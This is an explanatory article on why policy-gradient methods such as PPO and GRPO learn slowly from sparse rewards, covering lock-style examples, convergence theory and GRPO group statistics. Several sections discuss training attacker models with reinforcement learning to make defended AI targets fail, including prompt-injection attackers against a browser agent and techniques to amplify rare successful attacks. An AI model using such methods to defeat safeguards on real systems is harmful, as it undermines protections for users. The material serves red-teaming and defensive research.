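# Why policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO explore poorly under sparse adversarial rewards

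## Policy gradients, sparse rewards and rare failures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm then adjusts the program to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Policy-gradient methods are one family of these algorithms. They include Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI introduced in 2017, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Developers use both to train large language models.

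PPO and GRPO train a model on its own attempts. Much of their appeal is that they need only a way to score those attempts, not a supply of correct answers. But the model has little to learn from when hardly any attempt succeeds. The problem is worst when success means making a well-defended system fail. Developers set such tasks in red teaming, where they attack their own models to find weaknesses before outsiders do, and some now train a second model to do the attacking. A good defence seldom fails, so the attacking model seldom receives a reward.

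### A lock with ten steps

Suppose a lock opens after ten correct choices in a row. Each step offers four options, one of them correct. A wrong choice ends the attempt with a reward of 0, and opening the lock earns a reward of 1.

The *state* is the situation in which a decision is made, here the choices made so far. An *action* is one of the four options. The *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems it is a neural network, and training changes its parameters. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, sampled from the policy and then scored. The *success probability*, s, is the chance that a rollout earns the reward.

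An untrained policy that picks uniformly among the four options has s = 1/4^10, so it needs 1,048,576 attempts on average to open the lock once. Three attempts in four end at the first step, and about one in a thousand gets the first five choices right.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent setup for agents, which are models that work through a task over many turns using tools. The policy conditions on the whole history of observations and actions, and a checker scores the finished rollout 0 or 1, for instance by running a test suite on a code change. One of the models trained on software tasks in the paper averaged 83.7 turns per rollout, with a single bit of feedback for all the decisions in those turns.

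Researchers have long used locks of this kind as test cases. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses one to show why exploration is harder over many steps than over one. Occasionally trying random actions is inefficient but works when each decision stands alone, whereas on a lock, the chance that random actions reach the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. *Curious Explorer* (2021) describes a more forgiving chain, in which three of four actions move one step back instead of ending the attempt. Under random exploration, gradient estimates from samples are still zero.

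The chance of opening the lock depends as much on the policy as on the lock. A policy that is right half the time at each step opens it about once in 1,024 attempts, while one that is right nine times in ten opens it in 35% of attempts. A reward is therefore rare only relative to a particular policy. This matters for language models because they never start from uniform guessing. Earlier training may put them far above chance on one task and below chance on another where their habitual answer is wrong.

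### The policy gradient

A policy-gradient method samples a batch of rollouts, scores them, and shifts the parameters so that actions which did better than expected become more probable and actions which did worse become less so. The *advantage* measures how much better a rollout or action did than a baseline. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the gradient, which in slightly simplified notation is

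g = average of [ Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here hₜ is the state at step t, aₜ the action sampled there, π(aₜ | hₜ) the probability the policy gave that action, and Aₜ the action's estimated advantage. The gradient ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability fastest. Training takes a small step along g, so the advantage sets the sign and size of each action's contribution to the update.

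Two features of the formula explain most of the trouble with rare rewards. The average covers only actions that the policy sampled, so an action it never tries gains probability only as a side effect of updates based on other samples. The advantage also multiplies every term, so if all advantages are zero, g is zero however many rollouts the batch contains. *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) describes policy-gradient methods as "local in nature" for similar reasons. They improve on the policy's current behaviour and do not search far from it.

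PPO obtains its baseline from a learned *value function*, typically a second network that predicts how much reward will follow from a given state. It also reuses each batch for several updates, which by itself is risky, because repeated steps on the same data can wreck the policy. PPO guards against this with the *probability ratio* ρₜ, the new probability of an action divided by its probability when the batch was sampled. For each action it maximises

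min( ρₜ · Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ )

where "clip" holds the ratio inside a band around 1. With ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than a fifth brings no further gain until the next batch. Taking the smaller of the two terms means that clipping can hide an improvement but never a deterioration. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the best result, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no restraint at all. The same caution slows the growth of anything rare. An action with a probability of one in ten thousand has no incentive, within one batch, to rise much past 1.2 in ten thousand.

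GRPO drops the value function. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, had practical reasons: for a language model the value function is usually another network of comparable size, and since the reward tends to arrive only at the last token, accurate predictions for all the earlier tokens are hard to learn. GRPO instead samples a *group* of K rollouts for the same prompt (64 in their experiments) and compares them with each other:

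Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

The reward of rollout i is rᵢ, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. With a single score at the end, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If K is 8 and two rollouts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The same happens if all eight succeed, so under a 0-or-1 reward only an *informative group*, one with at least one success and one failure, moves the policy towards success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the chance that all K rollouts fail as (1 − s)^K.

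Uninformative groups are common even on ordinary tasks. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) found that 74% of groups carried no signal during GRPO training on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises.

Implementations often add one or both of two terms. The *KL penalty* grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, which for language models is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The *entropy bonus* is a small term that grows as the output probabilities become more spread out, and Schulman and colleagues suggest it to ensure enough exploration. Neither term depends on the task's reward, so when no rollout succeeds, they can still change the policy but provide no information about which outputs would succeed.

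### Dense, sparse, absent and deceptive rewards

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2021) uses the example of a household robot going to a coffee machine. If the robot is rewarded only on arrival, the reward is *sparse*, meaning that it is zero for almost every rollout. A reward for each bit of distance covered towards the machine is *dense*, and the robot can learn from it straight away, but it may be *deceptive* because heading straight for the machine can lead into a dead end. A dense reward also risks reward hacking, in which the robot collects the reward in a way the designer never intended, such as by knocking over furniture.

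With a dense reward of 0.1 for every correct choice, a quarter of random attempts at the ten-step lock receive some reward at the first step. Once the policy has learned that step, about a quarter of its attempts receive more reward at the second, and so on. The number of attempts needed therefore grows roughly linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially.

With the sparse reward, an attempt that fails at the tenth step scores the same as one that fails at the first, even though the rollouts show where each attempt ended. A person who noted where each attempt ended would repeat the choices known to work, try a new option at the point of failure, and open the lock after 16 attempts on average and 31 at most. PPO and GRPO do not use this information because they compute the advantage only from the reward, which does not record where an attempt failed.

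Henaff (2019), in *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*, ran PPO on a related lock with up to twenty levels and four actions, two of which lead to an unrecoverable dead state. Uniform guessing opens the twenty-level version about once in a million attempts, the same odds as the ten-step lock, since 2^20 equals 4^10. At the longer lengths, PPO never collected a reward. A deep Q-network, which learns to predict the value of each action and replays stored experience, did well on the same lock, so the failure does not extend to all reinforcement learning. Henaff found the network's success surprising and reports that it depended heavily on implementation details. With a bonus for unfamiliar observations (random network distillation, or RND), PPO did better and eventually succeeded after a great many episodes.

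Ecoffet and colleagues report a starker case from simulated robotics. A robot arm had to pick up an object and place it on a particular shelf, and it was rewarded only for completing the task. PPO trained for a billion frames without receiving any reward. The same team's Go-Explore, which stores the situations it has reached and restarts from them, solved the task.

Having *no reward at all* is a different problem from having a sparse one. Agarwal and colleagues ran PPO in mazes where the reward was always zero. The gradient was therefore also zero, and the share of the maze that the agent visited stayed about the same over ten million steps. In practice, this problem usually appears as a *cold start*, where the initial policy never succeeds and training has no reward to use. More computing time will eventually find a sparse reward, but it can't help if there is none. A run of failures is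 poor evidence of which problem a developer has, because someone guessing at the ten-step lock, which can be opened, has a 39% chance of failing a million times in a row.

A deceptive reward fails for the opposite reason. It supplies plenty of gradient, but the gradient leads away from the goal. Agarwal and colleagues built a lock with ten actions per step, nine of them fatal. The agent received a small penalty for each correct step, no penalty for a fatal one, and a large reward only at the end. PPO solved the two-step version in all 20 runs and the versions with five, ten and fifteen steps in none. They attribute the failures to the misleading penalties, but random guessing would also solve the five-step version only once in 100,000 tries, so this experiment alone cannot separate deception from rarity. Henaff's experiment comes closer to separating them because it includes the same lock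 with and without misleading rewards. In the main comparison, the deep Q-network coped with the sparse version at longer lengths but got stuck on the deceptive one, as did every other method except Henaff's own. Sampling more from the current policy helps little here because it only reinforces the wrong actions.

### When the reward is for breaking something

An *attacker* is a model or search procedure that looks for failures in a *target*, the system under test. The attacker earns an *adversarial reward* when the target, which was built to resist failure, fails. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a language model to attack defended target models. The attacker received a reward of 1 if the target did what the attack was designed to make it do and 0 otherwise. Against strong defences, most rollouts early in training scored 0.

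This reward's sparsity is harder to reduce than in a domain like mathematics, where a trainer can start with easy problems and work up. Yin and colleagues point out that the difficulty of an attacker's task comes mainly from the target and its defences, which the attacker's trainer cannot easily weaken. The trainer can start with a weaker target, but attacks that work on it may not work on a stronger one.

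The reward also doesn't distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts. A target that almost complied and one that was never close to complying both return a refusal, and both refusals score 0. Ordinary tasks have a milder form of this problem. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* describes groups in which some answers are partly correct but all earn zero reward. *Learning from Failures* (2026) notes that even when a group contains a success, GRPO gives every failed rollout the same negative advantage, however close it came. A reader can still see what is correct in a half-right program, but a refusal may not show how close the attack came, because developers trained the target to refuse. Yin and colleagues similarly observe that a failed attempt rules out one approach, while a successful one exposes an actual weakness.

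OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained with reinforcement learning against its own browser agent, a model that reads web pages and acts on them for a user. When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI retrains the agent to resist it. Retraining is the purpose of the exercise, but it also removes the successes the attacker had been learning from. If the ten-step lock had ten working combinations and its owner disabled each one after its discovery, a guesser would need about 105,000 attempts on average to find the first. Once nine were disabled, finding the last would take more than another million.

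OpenAI calls reinforcement learning "well-suited to this sparse, delayed reward structure." This is fair for delayed rewards, since a policy gradient needs only a verdict at the end, with no scores for intermediate steps. It is less clear for rare rewards, because OpenAI gave its attacker additional help. The attacker could send a draft to a simulator, receive a full record of the target's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft several times before submitting it. OpenAI says that this gives richer feedback than a single pass or fail. The attacker was also a frontier language model from the outset, so its s was presumably far higher than a uniform guesser's. The post gives no success rates and no comparison with a plain 0-or-1 reward, so although it is good evidence that a well-equipped attacker can find failures, it is weak evidence about how PPO or GRPO would perform without these advantages.

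### First successes and different ones

In the lock that Agarwal and colleagues built, the agent's first action also sends it into one of two chains. One chain ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2, and nothing at the start shows which is which. PPO with the RND bonus overcame the misleading penalties and reached the end of one chain, but its policy then quickly became deterministic and it did not go back to explore the other. It ended with the larger reward in roughly half the runs, about what choosing a chain at random would give.

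Many applications need only one good solution, but a red team needs to know the various ways its target fails. An attacker that repeats the same successful attack ten thousand times reveals only one of them. Judging a search method therefore requires separate evidence on whether it can find a first success when its starting policy almost never produces one, and whether it can then find different successes.

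## What has been proved about policy gradients and exploration

Researchers have proved more about finding a first success than about finding different ones. The central result is that following the gradient reliably leads to a good policy only if the current policy already visits the states a good policy would visit. Most of the proofs concern idealised problems in which the algorithm has the exact gradient and can adjust the probability of each action in each state separately (a *tabular* policy). These assumptions remove sampling error and the effects of using a neural network, so any remaining failure comes from the method itself.

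### When a small gradient means a good policy

Gradient ascent stalls as the gradient approaches zero, which ideally would happen only at the best policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) works out when gradient ascent stalls only there.

The *value* V(π) of a policy is its expected total reward, with each later step discounted by a further factor γ, a number slightly below 1. Let d(s) be the share of its time that the current policy spends in state s, discounted in the same way, and d\*(s) the share for an optimal policy. The *gradient-domination lemma*, in simplified notation, is

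V\* − V(π) ≤ max over s of [ d\*(s) / d(s) ] · G(π)

V\* is the optimal value, and G(π) is the largest gain that the gradient predicts from moving towards any other policy. If the ratio is moderate, a policy with a small G(π) must be nearly optimal, but if the ratio is huge, the policy can be terrible even when G(π) is tiny.

The ratio appears because two averages use different weights. The gap between the current policy and an optimal one depends on the improvements still available in each state, weighted by how often the optimal policy visits that state, while the gradient weights the same improvements by how often the current policy visits it. The first average is at most the second multiplied by the largest ratio, over all states, of the optimal policy's weight to the current policy's weight.

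On the ten-step lock, an optimal policy reaches the last step every time, and a uniform guesser reaches it once in 262,144 (4^9) attempts. The lemma therefore allows a gap up to 262,144 times as large as the gain the gradient predicts.

A second form of the lemma replaces d(s) with μ(s), the probability that a training rollout starts in state s, and adds a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The largest value of d\*(s)/μ(s) is the *distribution mismatch coefficient*. A coefficient of 100 means that the share of time an optimal policy spends in some state is 100 times the probability that training starts there. An infinite coefficient means that an optimal policy visits a state where training never starts, as on any lock that always begins at step one. Learning may still be possible, since rollouts can reach the state by acting, but the second form then gives no finite bound on the gap.

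The coefficient also affects how fast learning is guaranteed to be. For gradient ascent directly on the action probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of updates needed. The bound grows with the square of the coefficient, so a coefficient ten times larger makes the bound a hundred times larger.

### A chain with almost no gradient

To show that some such condition is necessary, the same paper constructs a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each. Only one action leads towards the far end, where the only reward is. The agent always starts at the near end, and the discount factor is H/(H + 1). Proposition 4.1 considers any policy that gives every action some probability but gives the correct one less than 1/4 in every state. For a long enough chain, the size of the gradient is at most

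(1/3)^(H/4)

while the policy's value falls short of the optimum by at least

(H + 1)/8 − (H + 1)²/3^H

With H = 600, the gradient is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁷² and the gap is at least 75, on a problem where no policy's value can exceed 601. Standard 32-bit arithmetic would round such a gradient to zero. Even 64-bit arithmetic can store the gradient, but adding it to a probability of 0.2 would leave the probability unchanged.

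The proposition applies only to long chains. It covers the kth derivative of the value when k is at most H/(40 log 2H) − 1. With natural logarithms, this includes the ordinary gradient (k = 1) only from H = 562, and the second derivative, which measures curvature, only from H = 900. Some optimisation methods use curvature to escape flat regions, but on chains of that length the curvature is vanishingly small too. The proposition does not cover a lock with ten steps, but the gradient there is easy to calculate by hand. For a uniform guesser, the derivative of the success probability with respect to the probability of any one correct choice is 1/262,144.

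These results concern *exact* gradients, which point in the right direction, so in principle a very large step size could make up for how small they are. But a batch without a success gives a gradient estimate of zero, which produces no update at any step size, and 99.9% of batches of 1,000 uniform guesses at the lock contain no success.

Agarwal and colleagues note that methods designed to explore, starting with E³ and R-MAX around 2002, solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. Their proposition applies to methods that search for a policy with a small gradient. The initial policy already has one, so these methods stop there even though that policy performs very poorly.

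With exact gradients, the *natural policy gradient* avoids this problem. It rescales each update to cancel out the effect of how often the policy visits each state. In a state next to the reward, the correct action has a large advantage, so the policy there receives a full-sized update however rarely it reaches that state. The method comes within ε of the optimal value in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, whatever the mismatch coefficient. On the 600-step chain, about 720,000 updates would bring it within 1 of the optimal value.

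This matters for PPO, which is closely related to the natural policy gradient. But the guarantee requires exact advantages in states that the policy has almost never visited, and rollouts cannot provide them. The PC-PG paper by Agarwal and colleagues compares algorithms that learn from samples and start from one fixed state. In that comparison, both the natural and the plain policy gradient need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

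### Spreading out the starting points

If exploration fails because training always starts in the same place, an obvious remedy is to start it elsewhere. A developer with a simulator may be able to choose the starting state directly. Policy Cover-Policy Gradient (PC-PG) reaches other starting states without a simulator. It keeps the policies it has already trained, which together form a *policy cover*. A new rollout begins by running one of these policies for a while, and the policy in training then takes over from the state it reached. A bonus for visiting poorly covered states pushes each new policy beyond the states the old ones cover.

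On the ten-step lock, once a stored policy reliably makes the first three choices, new rollouts can begin at the fourth, where one guess in four is right. The stored policies also guard against forgetting. An agent that has learned to reach one part of the problem does not lose the way there when its current policy moves on. (Go-Explore's archives are another route to coverage, with stored states in place of stored policies.)

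Agarwal and colleagues prove that PC-PG finds a near-optimal policy with a number of samples polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the task. The proof extends to problems with infinitely many states if their rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The evidence for neural networks is experimental. The proof assumes that stored policies cover the same states when rerun, which is reasonable for a maze but less so for a target that its owner retrains between attempts.

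Good coverage of states is still not enough for every policy gradient. Language models, like most neural-network policies, produce probabilities with a *softmax*: the network gives each action a score, and the softmax exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to 1. For a tabular softmax policy, the gradient with respect to an action's score is proportional to

d(s) · π(a | s) · A(s, a)

The first factor is the share of time the policy spends in the state, the middle factor is the action's current probability, and A is the advantage. The middle factor creates a second way for the gradient to vanish. A policy can visit the right state constantly and still learn very slowly there if it gives the right action almost no probability.

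In their 2019 paper, Agarwal and colleagues proved that exact gradient ascent on a softmax policy eventually reaches the optimum if every state has some chance of being the start. They gave no rate and conjectured that it could be exponentially slow. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, confirmed that it can be even slower. They constructed a problem with at most three actions per state and gave the algorithm every advantage: exact gradients, an initial policy that chooses uniformly, and a starting distribution that is uniform over all states, so that the mismatch coefficient is at most the number of states |S|. With step size η, plain softmax gradient ascent still needs at least on the order of

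(1/η) · |S|^(2^(c/(1 − γ)))

updates to get reasonably close to the optimum, where c is a constant. The exponent is itself exponential in 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter.

The construction is a chain of states in which the policy learns the right actions in sequence. The number of updates needed for each main state is at least about the number needed for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if the first state takes a million updates, the third takes at least a billion, the fifth about 3 × 10¹³ and the seventh about 10²⁰. Li and colleagues trace the delay to *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a later reward.

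The paper contrasts this result with the fast convergence of the natural policy gradient, and suggests that the difference helps explain why PPO works better in practice than the plain method. It does not claim that PPO is just as slow. The bad case is also elaborate, with a number of states that must grow at least as fast as the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ). It refutes the idea that a wide starting distribution always suffices, but does not show how often ordinary problems behave this way.

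Later convergence proofs still tend to assume a wide starting distribution. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, study a different mismatch, which arises because common implementations of PPO and similar methods ignore discounting when they sample states. They prove that tabular policies converge to the optimum despite this error, assuming that every relevant state has a positive chance of being the starting state. Because of this assumption, the theorem does not address whether a policy can reach those states by exploring.

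### Entropy and coverage bonuses

Another approach is to add a term to the objective that favors spreading probability across actions. Agarwal and colleagues use a *log barrier*, a penalty that grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. With this penalty, exact softmax gradient ascent needs only polynomially many updates, although the bound still contains the square of the mismatch coefficient. The more common entropy bonus never exceeds the logarithm of the number of actions, so an action can lose nearly all its probability with only a small reduction in the bonus. Whether it gives a comparable guarantee was an open question at the time of their paper.

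Both terms encourage variety in actions. On a long chain, this is a weak substitute for variety in *states*, because a maximum-entropy policy chooses uniformly among the four actions and almost never gets far. *MADE* (Zhang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2021) tested a bonus on the states. In its chain experiment, the bonus is the sum of √d(s, a) over all states and actions, where d(s, a) is the share of time the policy spends taking action a in state s.

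The square root gives rare visits more weight. If a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching some state, the ordinary gradient for a reward there is around a millionth, whereas the gradient of the square-root bonus is around a thousandth. States on the way there give even larger gradients, so the policy has a gradient to follow long before it gets near the reward.

Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of exact policy gradient on the chain: the plain method, one with an entropy bonus, one with the log-barrier penalty and one with their coverage bonus. The plain method converged very slowly, as the theory predicts. The coverage bonus appeared to beat both entropy-based methods and quickly reached an optimal policy. The learning curves cover only one small problem, so they support a ranking but not a general estimate of the speed-up. Zhang and colleagues also state that both entropy-based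 methods have been proved to converge exponentially in the number of updates. For the log barrier, the paper they cite proves only a polynomial rate, and even that result gives no finite bound here because the chain's mismatch coefficient is infinite.

Exact gradients overstate the benefit of a coverage bonus in particular, because they include the bonus for states that no rollout has reached. An agent that learns from samples can collect a bonus only for states it has visited. Zhang and colleagues used exact gradients to study optimisation separately from exploration. They tested exploration in other experiments, where they estimated coverage from collected data. Within 90 million steps on MiniGrid, a set of maze-like tasks with keys and locked doors, their sampled bonus solved every task, while all but one of the rival methods solved at most half.

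### A pretrained model's coverage

Recent theory on language models takes the pretrained *base model* as its starting point and asks how much probability that model already gives to good responses. Work in this area usually treats a whole response as a single action, so the mismatch between states becomes a mismatch between responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define the *coverage coefficient* as the largest value of

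π\*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)

over prompts x and responses y. Here π\* is the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty for departing from the base model. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses one would have to draw from the base model to see a high reward by chance. If only one response earns the reward and π\* nearly always gives it, the coefficient is close to 1/s.

Foster and colleagues count two costs separately: the number of responses that the algorithm samples and the number that it submits for a reward. For an attacker, the first is the number of drafts and the second is the number of trials against the target. Methods that simply sample from the current policy and update it pay for poor coverage in trials. Methods that deliberately seek informative responses can avoid this and need a number of trials that does not depend on coverage at all. But Foster and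 colleagues prove that no algorithm in their framework can avoid paying in drafts. Unless it submits a sizeable fraction of all possible responses for a reward, the number it must sample is at least of the order of

min( e^(β²n/2) , e^(1/(2β)) , C )

where C is the coverage coefficient, β the strength of the KL penalty, and n the number of features that the model uses to represent a response.

In the proof, only one response among very many is good, and the algorithm has to find it. It must either search blindly through the policy's parameters for a setting that makes this response likely, which takes time exponential in n, or sample from the base model until the response turns up, which takes about C draws.

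The KL penalty limits how much training can increase rare successes. With a maximum reward of 1, the best penalised policy can raise the probability of any response by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1. If the base model succeeds once in a billion attempts, even perfect optimisation with that β leaves a success rate of about 1 in 45,000, because the added penalty for a higher rate would outweigh the added reward.

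The same paper introduces SpannerSampling, an algorithm that comes close to the best possible on both measures. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model but requests rewards only for those that differ in ways it hasn't yet tested. It then fits a model of the reward and uses it to select among further samples from the base model. Much of the exploration therefore happens by sampling and filtering. Foster and colleagues prove that this is essential, because no method that explores only with policies from the class it is training can be efficient in both data and computing time.

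They also find one way to reduce the dependence on C. If the algorithm can return to a partial response and explore from there, and the optimal policy satisfies some further conditions, the relevant ratio is for a single token instead of the whole sequence. For a uniform guesser at the ten-step lock, the ratio is about a million for the whole sequence and 4 for each step.

Policy-gradient training can lose good initial coverage, however. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient from which PPO and GRPO descend. It constructs a case with a single prompt in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six, so drawing a handful of responses and keeping the best would work well. REINFORCE with exact gradients instead drives the probability of the best response down to an exponentially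 small value and then takes exponentially long to recover, even though the average reward rises throughout. The paper calls this *coverage collapse*. To come within ε of the optimum, REINFORCE needs a number of updates exponential in 1/√ε.

A policy-gradient update can make the best response less likely. Suppose a model gives a perfect response (reward 1) with probability 1/6, a decent one (reward 0.9) with probability 2/3 and a bad one (reward 0) with probability 1/6. The average reward is about 0.77, so the perfect response has the largest advantage. But the softmax gradient multiplies each response's advantage by its probability, so the decent response's logit rises more than twice as fast as the perfect one's. After the first small update, the perfect response is slightly less likely.

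A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy improve substantially takes effect only after coverage has been lost. Huang and colleagues propose periodically resetting the reference policy to the latest version of the model. A strong penalty then keeps each stage close to the last, while the stages add up to a large change. They prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with such resets need a number of samples and updates that grows only polynomially with 1/ε and with C, the average number of draws from the base model needed to see a best response. The resets can only preserve coverage that the base model already has. In their bound for PPO without clipping, the numbers of samples and updates both grow in proportion to C, so a base model that succeeds once in a million attempts multiplies both by a million.

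This particular collapse requires intermediate rewards. For a single prompt and a 0-or-1 reward, the average reward is the success probability, so one cannot rise while the other falls. An attacker trained on a pass-or-fail verdict is therefore safe from this collapse on any one prompt, at least while the model treats prompts independently. If the attacker is trained on partial credit, attempts that score moderately well could crowd out a rarer kind that succeeds completely.

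### From worst cases to a particular model

Each lower bound shows that at least one bad problem exists, but not how common such problems are, and a pretrained language model may not meet the bounds' conditions. Proposition 4.1 requires a policy that gives the correct action less than a 1/4 chance in every state. A model that is right nine times in ten at each step of the ten-step lock reaches the last step in 39% of attempts, so the ratio in the gradient-domination lemma is 2.6 instead of 262,144. But if the same model gives the correct choice at just one early step a probability of one in a million, the ratio is over a million, even though the model is still right nine times in ten at every other step.

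Another difference is that a language model shares its parameters across all prompts, whereas a tabular policy learns about each state separately. Success on one prompt can therefore raise or lower the chance of success on another that has never produced a reward. Foster and colleagues and Huang and colleagues allow for some sharing, but their main guarantees assume that training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features. Foster and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning large models sometimes behaves this way, and they present their setting as a starting point. Huang and colleagues also assume that the reward is a linear function of those features, which is a strong assumption when the reward is another system's decision to comply or refuse.

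The more favourable theorems are also limited, because they take C as given. A developer can use them to work out how the amount of training needed grows as success becomes rarer, but can only find out by running attempts whether a given model breaks a given target once in fifty attempts or once in a billion.

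## What PPO and GRPO learn from a finite batch with few or no successes

A developer running attempts against a target can learn about s only from finite batches. Under a 0-or-1 reward, what GRPO learns from a batch depends on how many of the groups are informative, which follows directly from s.

### How often a group is informative

If each rollout for a prompt succeeds independently with probability s, all K fail with probability (1 − s)^K and all K succeed with probability s^K. In every other case the group contains both outcomes, so

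P(informative) = 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, average this quantity over the training prompts to describe whether an attacker can learn from a given target. For groups of 16, it falls steeply as successes become rare:

| Success probability s | Informative groups | Rollouts per informative group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 20 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 108 |
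| 0.001 | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | about 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 in 62,500 | about 1,000,000 |

When s is small, the formula is close to K · s, so getting one informative group takes about 1/s rollouts whatever the group size. At s = 0.001, a group of 64 is informative 6.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a group of 16, but it uses four times as many rollouts.

An average success rate can overstate how many groups are informative. If 100 prompts all have s = 0.01, 15% of groups are informative. If two of them have s = 0.5 and the other 98 have s = 0, the average is still 0.01, but only 2% of groups are informative.

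The formula fits real data well. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied it to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using the share of 64 attempts at each problem that the language model Llama-3.1-8B got right. The formula predicts that 32% of groups of 16 carry no signal, and drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 30%. Bay and Yearick also count 11.2% of the problems as uninformative at every group size, namely those where all 64 attempts succeeded or all 64 failed. That figure is too high, because a problem with s = 0.01 has a 53% chance of producing 64 failures in a row, and further sampling would eventually turn up a success.

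The KL penalty still acts on uninformative groups, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out. At the start of training it usually has no effect, because the policy and the reference model are identical and the penalty is at its minimum. But once a success has moved the policy, every uninformative group only pulls it back towards the reference model. At s = 0.001 and K = 16, there are on average about 62 uninformative groups between one informative group and the next.

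### One success among fifteen failures

In a group of 16 with one success, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, or 0.242. The success gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. The fifteen failures' advantages add up to −3.87, which cancels the success's advantage. The advantages sum to zero for any number of successes because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

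Bay and Yearick prove a more general result for the first update on a fresh batch, leaving aside the KL penalty. For any informative group,

update = σ · (ḡ₊ − ḡ₋)

where ḡ₊ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the successful rollouts and ḡ₋ the same average over the failed ones. A lone success therefore has as much weight as all fifteen failures together. The update is also fairly large: its factor of 0.242 is about half the maximum of 0.5, which an even split produces.

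This result contradicts the claim in PISmith (Yin et al.) that the majority of failures dilute the rare successes in GRPO's gradient, if that claim is about the weights within a group. But rare successes can lose influence in other ways.

Averaging over the batch is the clearest reason a rare success has little effect on the policy. At a success rate of s = 0.001, a batch of 64 groups contains about one informative group on average. The other groups don't oppose the success, but averaging over all 64 divides the informative group's update by 64. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, avoids this by discarding uninformative groups and sampling replacements, but it doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed to find a success. Yin and colleagues note that against a strong defence, DAPO would discard almost the entire batch.

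Within a group, the outcome also depends on how the gradients of different rollouts add up. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) gives the change in the log-probability of rollout i as

η · Σⱼ Aⱼ ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩

where η is the step size, gᵢ is the gradient of rollout i's log-probability, and the inner product ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ measures how far a change that makes rollout j more likely does the same for rollout i. For a lone success in a group of 16, the sum comes to 3.87 times the difference between the squared length of its own gradient and its average overlap with the failures.

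If the failures have little in common with the success, the overlap is near zero and the success gains almost its full increase in probability. If they share most of its wording, making them less likely also makes the success less likely, which cancels most of the gain. The success can even become less likely overall if the failures' gradients point the same way as its own and are longer. The weights alone don't determine which case applies, and the result may depend on whether the attacker makes small variations on one idea or tries unrelated ideas.

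Output length can also matter, because some implementations give every token in the batch equal weight instead of averaging over each rollout's tokens before averaging over rollouts. In those implementations, if each failure is twice as long as the success, the failures together have twice its total weight, and the cancellation no longer holds.

PISmith multiplies the advantage of successes when they are rare. With the paper's settings, the multiplier for one success in 16 is 4.5, which raises the success's advantage from 3.87 to 17.4 and leaves the advantages of the failures unchanged. This is the ordinary GRPO update plus an extra term that makes the successful output more likely, much as supervised training on that output would. The original weights were already balanced, so the multiplier favours successes, which may well speed up learning.

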